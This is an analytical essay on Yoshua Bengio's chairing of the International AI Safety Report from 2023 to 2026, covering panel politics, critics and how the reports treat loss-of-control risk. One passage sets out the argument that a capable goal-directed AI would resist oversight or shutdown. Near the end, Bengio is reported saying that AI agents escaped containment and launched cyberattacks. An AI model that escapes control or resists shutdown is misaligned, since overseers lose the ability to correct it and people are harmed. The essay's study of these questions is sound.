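Sanjay Modgil of King's College London had wanted philosophers and social and political scientists at the centre of the government's work on AI safety, and Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London had asked for more experts in language technology and social science. Bengio told Hemmadi that he expected to call on people from ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons, and the social and political sciences, as well as AI. The plan went some way to meeting the academics' requests, but he named nobody.

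Martin was writing after the summit, when Bengio's appointment was public. He thought that world leaders would one day have to accept or reject "doomerism" as the main focus of policy, but that Bletchley was "not yet that moment". He evidently did not take the appointment as a sign that governments had decided.

### Objections to an IPCC for AI

On 24 October, nine days before the announcement, the online magazine Spiked had attacked the idea of an expert panel. Its article *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) responded to Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety. Spiked agreed with them that politicians needed to know what they were regulating. But it thought a panel of experts would not be impartial, because experts, more than politicians or the public, were making "some of the most outlandish and misleading claims about AI".

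This objection was made to a different plan, but it fits Bengio better than most of the criticism from those weeks, because he was an eminent expert who was alarmed. Taken strictly, though, it would exclude every scientist who had looked at the question and come away worried. A panel drawn only from scientists who were unworried or had said nothing would also be biased. It would be fairer to judge a chair by how he treats evidence against his own opinion, but nobody could know that in November 2023.

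After the summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked Sunak's plan. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which introduces an article for Forbes, says that critics find the IPCC's climate reports too pessimistic because they stress risks and play down uncertainty and good news. It also says that scientists feel pressure to conform, which pushes sceptics to the margins, and that governments can "stack author teams with ideologically-aligned scientists". CEI expected a panel on AI to repeat these mistakes.

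CEI also conflated Sunak's panel with IPAIS and with a body that might approve AI models before their release. The report that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support could not approve anything or recommend that anyone else do so. CEI wrote that "like-minded governments" had agreed on the panel, but that was the group in Sunak's session on testing, whereas the countries that had accepted the report included China.

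The complaint about author teams is harder to dismiss, although CEI aimed it at governments. Under the Bletchley plan, governments would nominate only the advisers, so they could not fill the writing team with allies. A chair who recruited the writers could, so anyone who took CEI's complaint seriously had more reason to worry about Bengio than about the ministers.

Bengio wanted experts from many fields, but this only partly answers the charge of groupthink. Specialists in chemical weapons and ethics have different training, but they may agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. To guard against groupthink, he also needed people who disagreed with him about that risk. The UK had not yet published any rule for recording dissent.

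While CEI feared that the report would be too pessimistic, Bengio told Hemmadi that he was worried about lobbying to weaken it. Companies and countries with large resource industries had reportedly lobbied to weaken the IPCC's conclusions in the same way. Bengio thought the tight timetable could limit the interference. It probably could, since lobbyists would have less time to organise, but sceptics who thought a draft too gloomy would also have less time to show why, and their criticism would improve the report.

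In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, a statement aimed at Schmidt, CEI director Jessica Melugin said that the visionaries of AI knew their technical field but were "woefully unfamiliar with the limits, perils and history of regulation". If she was right, the UK was right to stop its scientists from recommending regulation. CEI later opposed Schmidt's version of the idea in *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, arguing that markets would handle AI better than state planners. The title of Arizona State University's *An IPCC For AI Is A Failure Mode* (2023), published on 6 November, suggests that scepticism about the model extended beyond think tanks.

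### How people read the choice of Bengio

Writers on AI safety were generally pleased with the summit, but few emphasized the appointment. Mowshowitz did, in one sentence, writing that another government report would be "the opposite of news" if Bengio were not chairing it. He did not say whether he meant Bengio's fame or his opinions, but the opinions probably mattered to him, since he complained several times in the same post that the summit's official texts had avoided existential risk.

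Ian Hogarth, the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote that he was "so excited" about Bengio because the way to build on the consensus at Bletchley was by "solidifying the evidence base". His praise is weak evidence of outside opinion, because Bengio sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and Hogarth was listing the summit's successes. Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher who had helped propose six goals for the summit, also judged it a success. When he reviewed those goals, he counted the British and American safety institutes as the beginnings of new institutions and did not mention the report.

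Control AI, a campaign group, was disappointed that the Declaration did not mention extinction, and Mowshowitz was sorry that Sunak had left it out of his closing speech. Both wanted governments to share Bengio's alarm and were watching for signs of it. They would probably have celebrated Bengio's appointment more if they had seen it as such a sign.

Journalists and officials described Bengio quite differently. Perrigo introduced him only as a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Scully called him one of the "Godfathers of AI". Neither mentioned his warnings when describing the appointment. Hemmadi wrote that the report was meant to help policymakers appreciate what Bengio believed were the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. Readers of Perrigo or Scully would have expected a neutral summary by an eminent scientist, while Hemmadi's readers might have expected a government-backed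 argument for Bengio's own views. The UK's terms support the expectation of a neutral summary, but Hemmadi had just interviewed Bengio, who would write the report.

Bengio was encouraged by the summit. In Mila's statement, he said he was "honoured" by the appointment and that the report would set out "the scientific lay of the land" as a basis for cooperation. He told Hemmadi that many more governments now understood the risk and had "an informal commitment to do something". He added that they would not "be able to regulate something … that they don't master".

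Sunak had made much the same point at the Royal Society, but he gave it as a reason not to rush to regulate, whereas Bengio wanted governments to learn quickly so that they could regulate soon. Both men could support the report without agreeing on what should follow it.

Bengio also told Hemmadi that researchers were writing many more papers on AI safety and governance, which he partly credited to public discussion, press coverage and open letters. He had signed at least three of those letters, so the literature he was to summarise had grown partly because of warnings like his own. He therefore could not take the number of papers about a risk as a measure of its seriousness, though this does not make the papers wrong.

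### The call for licences

In the same interview, the day after his appointment, Bengio called for a licensing regime for advanced models. He thought the summit's agreement on testing gave the work to the wrong party, and that companies should have to show independent scientists, commissioned by governments, that their products were safe before getting a licence. Governments would then monitor companies and withdraw the licence from any that misbehaved. Champagne, whom Hemmadi had asked about licences the day before, did not rule them out but wanted to see whether Canada's allies adopted them.

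Bengio broke no rule by saying this. He had told the US Senate much the same in July, so the UK had little reason to be surprised, and dropping the idea when he took the post would have looked evasive. He was also contradicting the prime minister, who had announced his appointment the day before. This is some evidence that Bengio did not feel bound by the UK government's policy.

His proposal depended on whether anyone can show that a frontier model is safe, a scientific question within the report's scope. Suppose the report found that existing tests could not show this. The finding might be accurate, and the report could state it without recommending any policy. But a reader who knew Bengio's position could infer that no company should get a licence, since a licence would require proof of safety that nobody could supply. An opponent of licensing would then have a reason to distrust the finding,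 however good the evidence for it.

The interview therefore threatened the report's credibility more than its accuracy. Bengio could have reduced the problem by declining to discuss regulation until the first version was out. But he would have given up about six months of advocacy at a time when he thought superhuman AI might be only five years away.

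## How the appointment was tested, 2024 to 2026

When Bengio was appointed in November 2023, nobody could know how he would treat evidence against his own opinion. By February 2026 he had chaired an interim report and two full ones. During that time, governments had several chances to replace him or leave the project. Britain kept him after a change of government, while the United States declined to back the second full report.

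### The panel and what it could demand

Donelan and Bengio presented the advisory panel in Montréal on 1 February 2024. It had 32 members, one each for 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD joined later. The UK Government published the names in the interim report that May. The United States nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the Ditchley Park statement with Bengio. Juha Heikkilä, a European Commission official, represented the EU, and Amandeep Gill, the secretary-general's technology envoy, represented the UN.

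The panel was less academic than Clifford had told MPs to expect. Only five of the 32 members were listed with a university, and more than half worked for a government, a public agency or an international body. Japan sent Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, although the UK had asked for people without big commercial interests. The panel could probably tell Bengio what governments would find hard to accept, but it was less able to check his reading of the research.

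The procedures the UK Government published that February gave Bengio the final say, so the panel's strongest right was to have an objection printed. Bengio had to convene and chair at least two panel meetings during each report, and members were entitled to see a near-final version. Each government chose its own nominee, so he could not veto members.

Bengio said in the UK Government's announcement that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report. This made the governments' role sound larger than it was under the rules issued the same day, which assigned the writing to people Bengio would appoint.

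### Whom Bengio recruited

Some of the 2023 critics had feared a report by scientists who all thought alike. Bengio's choice of writers and advisers is the most direct evidence on this point, because he alone made it.

Bengio's writers for the interim report included Mantas Mazeika, who had co-written an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and Deborah Raji, known for exposing racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and Vidushi Marda, the delegate who had called the decisions at Bletchley opaque. The number of contributors grew from 75 to 96 for the UK government's full report of January 2025. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, joined as a writer. Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts that AI will soon transform the economy, joined as senior advisers.

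This group was broader than the critics had predicted, but Sören Mindermann, who worked most closely on the text as scientific lead of both reports, shared Bengio's concerns. He worked at Mila and had co-written *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Bengio in October 2023. Five of the 32 senior advisers listed in January 2025 had also co-written that paper: Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song. The writing group and the advisers included sceptics, but none of them led the work.

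Yann LeCun is on neither list. Meta, where he then worked, was one of the companies that reviewed the January 2025 report, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Bengio had worried in 2023 that lobbyists would try to weaken the findings. He kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next version. According to the UK Government, the chair and writers considered all the feedback and neither industry nor government influenced the content, but checking that would require the reviewers' comments.

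### How the reports described loss of control

Loss of control is a good test of bias because Bengio had argued publicly that it could happen and that governments should act immediately. The two reports, published eight months apart, both discuss it at length.

| Subject | UK Government, interim report, May 2024 | UK government, full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of the day | No significant risk, because their abilities were limited | Not capable of undermining human control |
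| Expert opinion | Implausible to some, likely to others, and to a third group a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention | The same three positions, but the third group now saw a "modest-likelihood" risk |
| The 2023 extinction statement | Hundreds of researchers signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control" | Loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign |
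| Mathematical arguments | Hard to apply to real systems | Did not directly imply that the behaviour was likely in practice |
| Relevant abilities | Still limited | "Modest" advances since the interim report |

Two of the changes favour Bengio's view. "Modest" suggests a higher probability than "low", and the newer account of the extinction statement makes it stronger evidence of concern about loss of control. Neither passage mentions that Bengio had signed the statement. A brief disclosure would have helped readers judge the evidence.

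The writers also included objections that Bengio might have preferred to answer. One argument for expecting loss of control is that most goals are harder to reach if an overseer can interfere, so a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to escape oversight. Even a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Some researchers have formalised this argument mathematically and concluded that most of the ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power or resist control.

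In January 2025 Bengio's group wrote that some key models of this kind "wrongly assume" that all ways of generalising are equally likely, and that researchers do not yet understand well what it means for a current model to have a goal. Both reports also point out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so a loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Anyone trying to alarm readers would have had good reason to cut these passages.

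The subject also did not crowd out others. It took up about three of the 27 pages on risks in the interim report and ten of about 95 in the January 2025 report, roughly a tenth each time. The later report had eight pages on bias and eleven on the environment, which Bengio had promised after the interim report to cover in more detail. Page counts are a crude measure, but they give little support to the fear that he would let catastrophe dominate.

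Another weakness of the wording is that both reports set out three positions without estimating how many experts held each. This favoured whichever group was in the minority, whether that was the researchers who thought loss of control implausible or those who thought it a serious possibility. In 2023 Bengio had suggested asking experts for separate probabilities and combining their answers, which would have helped here. His group did acknowledge in the interim report that there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control and that opinions could not replace research.

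The interim report's conclusion comes closer to advocacy. The group wrote there that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The principle holds that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, much as Bengio had argued in August 2023. The group's sentence is vague enough to be read as a remark about research, but it fits poorly in a report barred from making recommendations.

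In January 2025 the group instead described an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures might be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for proof might leave society unprepared. On loss of control, it told policymakers to consider both the cost of preparing and the chance that the danger would never appear. LeCun could probably have accepted most of that.

Bengio's personal contribution is easiest to see in a two-page note he added to the January 2025 report. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Bengio wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, with potentially "profound implications for AI risks". He also wrote that there was no evidence yet of the model's real-world effects, and none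 to confirm or rule out major new risks.

The note appears before the key findings, and several findings refer readers to it. Bengio signed it so readers could tell it apart from the group's work. Another chair might have left the news for the next edition. His expectation held up. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to a release from the chair's office carried by PR Newswire.

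Overall, the texts are more balanced than Bengio's own writing of 2023. Readers cannot tell from them how much of the balance came from him, and the UK has not published the drafts, the panel's comments or a record of which sentences he settled. Kapoor, Narayanan or a cautious official may have softened passages that he would have written more strongly. But he had appointed the sceptics himself and could reject their changes.

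### The Irish objection and other reviews

One panel member used the right to have an objection printed in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and an official at its science funding agency, found the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the group had described the future as open, but he thought the language could leave readers believing that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

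In a second note, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects public information, education and democracy. He also wanted future editions to discuss human rights assessments done before an AI system is built or deployed, and called their absence a significant omission. Across the two notes, he complained that the report was too gloomy and that it neglected social harms. Critics of the summit had made both complaints in 2023.

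Only one of 32 members objected in print, which suggests that most found the text acceptable. Some of the others may have had reservations they thought too small to publish, or may not have wanted to disagree publicly with a project their government supported. Seoighe's criticism may also have reflected other people's opinions. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

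Seoighe might have welcomed two statements in the next edition. Bengio's group wrote near the front that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective, and warned in the key findings that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". It is unknown whether the group added these lines because of him. The contents page of the January 2025 report lists no section for differing views, although the rules also allowed members to record dissent in footnotes.

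Reviewers outside the panel mostly noticed how much the experts disagreed. Computer Weekly headlined its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quoted the chief scientist of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who called the interim report "brave and insightful", but Australia's panel member came from the same agency, so this is hardly an outside opinion.

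Published verdicts on Bengio's chairing from scientists who doubt the extreme risks are hard to find. Several of the best-known sceptics worked on the report, and Princeton's own account, Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (2025), presents its researchers' contribution as an achievement. Neither Kapoor nor Narayanan seems to have publicly accused Bengio of slanting the text. Contributors have some reason to be polite about a report that carries their names, but both men had publicly criticised AI research before. LeCun continued to dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe in strong terms, but his remarks were not about Bengio's conduct as chair.

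### A second term under a new government

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, two months after the interim report. The new Labour government kept the report and its chair, though it could have dropped the report as a Conservative project or appointed a chair of its own. Peter Kyle, who had replaced Donelan as technology secretary, wrote a foreword to the January 2025 report with Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, in which they thanked Bengio and promised to maintain the effort. Kyle had not been involved in choosing Bengio, so his support is better evidence of satisfaction with him than Donelan's would have been.

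The UK extended Bengio's term for 2025 by agreement with the participating countries. Officials did not say how they had consulted those countries or whether anyone had proposed another candidate. By then the governments had seen an interim report and could judge his work, which they could not have done at Bletchley. Keeping a chair is also easier than finding one, particularly with a summit in Paris days away.

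In his forewords to both reports, Bengio thanked the UK for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". There is no public sign that either government tried to change a finding. The work became less visibly British over time. In January 2025 the secretariat included eight people from the UK's AI Safety Institute and two from Mila. The report later moved from the government's website to its own, and the chair's office announced the second edition from Montréal in February 2026.

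The early worry that the report would be out of date by the time it was published proved partly justified. Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions. After the first, in October 2025, the team argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to a later article in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

Bengio again chaired the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, gave a comment for the announcement. Kapoor again contributed to the report.

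By then Bengio was also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he had launched in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. The report evaluates technical methods of making AI safer, so he was overseeing an assessment of a field in which his own organisation was promoting an approach. The chair's office named the post in its release. This conflict of interest is more ordinary than the one raised by his opinions on catastrophe, and other contributors could manage it by handling the passages concerned. The UK could not have considered it in 2023 because LawZero did not yet exist.

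### The American decision of 2026

When the second edition came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final version, though he said American officials had commented on earlier ones. On his website, Bengio and colleagues counted 29 nations that had nominated a panel member, one fewer than in 2025.

The Trump administration does not seem to have objected to Bengio personally. It took office in January 2025, and that July the UK government's list of panel members showed a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. If the administration had found the chair unacceptable, it could have left the seat empty, as Australia's and the Philippines' were at the time. It would also have had little reason to comment on drafts.

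An objection to the content is harder to rule out. A government that sends comments and then refuses to sign may not have got the changes it wanted. But Bengio's group had left bias and environmental harm out of this edition, and those were probably the subjects most likely to annoy the administration. The rules also allowed a printed dissent like Seoighe's, which would have been a milder protest.

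The third possibility is that the refusal had little to do with the report. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, and was generally withdrawing from international commitments. This explanation best fits the administration's other actions, but it is still an inference. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, so the only account of the decision comes from Bengio, who chaired the report the US had refused to endorse.

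The US refusal did not affect the text, which needed no government's approval, but it weakened the claim that Bengio could keep the support of all the important governments. The UK had wanted a report that both the United States and China would accept, and for two years it had one. China stayed, and its state newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition favourably, noting the report's description of China's own AI safety framework and quoting Bengio's hope for cooperation. Another chair probably could not have kept the Americans. A more sceptical one might have removed any objection to the content, but not an objection to international bodies.

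### The UN scientific panel

Nine days later, on 12 February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of another expert body that included Bengio, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not for their governments. Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 applicants after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

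The American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate and should not dictate how countries govern AI. The vote was on the whole list, and the argument would have applied to any 40 scientists. This gives some support to the idea that the US objection to the Safety Report was also about international bodies. But the Safety Report was not a UN project, and the US had helped to start it. Two Americans sat on the UN panel despite the vote.

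The panel's members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Neither the UK nor Guterres could give Bengio the post, and the UK had no part in selecting the scientists and other experts who voted. Their vote is therefore the closest thing on record to the election that was not held at Bletchley. But they chose someone who had just run two similar reports, and he gained that experience through the UK's appointment, so it cannot show that the appointment was right in the first place.

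The panel also included some people from Bengio's earlier work. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), had been in his writing group in 2024 and 2025. Some overlap is natural, since few researchers have experience writing such assessments.

The UN panel published that report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where all 193 UN member states could then discuss the report. According to the United Nations, the panel will report every year, publish thematic briefs and contribute to a high-level review in 2027.

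Bengio thus helped to lead two regular assessments of overlapping research. His dual role makes it easier to divide the subjects between them and avoid contradictions, but it also makes each a weaker check on the other. If the UN panel confirms a judgement in the Safety Report, governments will want to know how independent that agreement is.

### Advocate and chair in late 2026

Bengio has continued to speak about policy, and has tried to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate. In his February 2026 interview with Transformer, he said as chair that the slow progress on managing risks left it to policymakers to act. He also argued, explicitly as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. The distinction is clear enough in print, but a minister who heard both remarks in one conversation could easily miss it.

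He went further on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents built by leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks in recent months. He called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and said the companies offered "no convincing technical solutions". In February his office had summarised the Safety Report's finding on the same subject more mildly, saying that many safeguards were improving but remained fallible. The difference suggests that he had not simply written his own opinions into the report, although the cyberattacks happened in between and could have changed a neutral expert's view as well.

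He was still giving such warnings in November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

It is unclear whether Bengio still chaired the International AI Safety Report in December 2026. His last known term as a ministerial appointee ended on 31 March, eight weeks after the second edition was published, and no announcement of a renewal or a successor has been found. The exact dates of that term became public late in the term, through a parliamentary answer, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that he has left.
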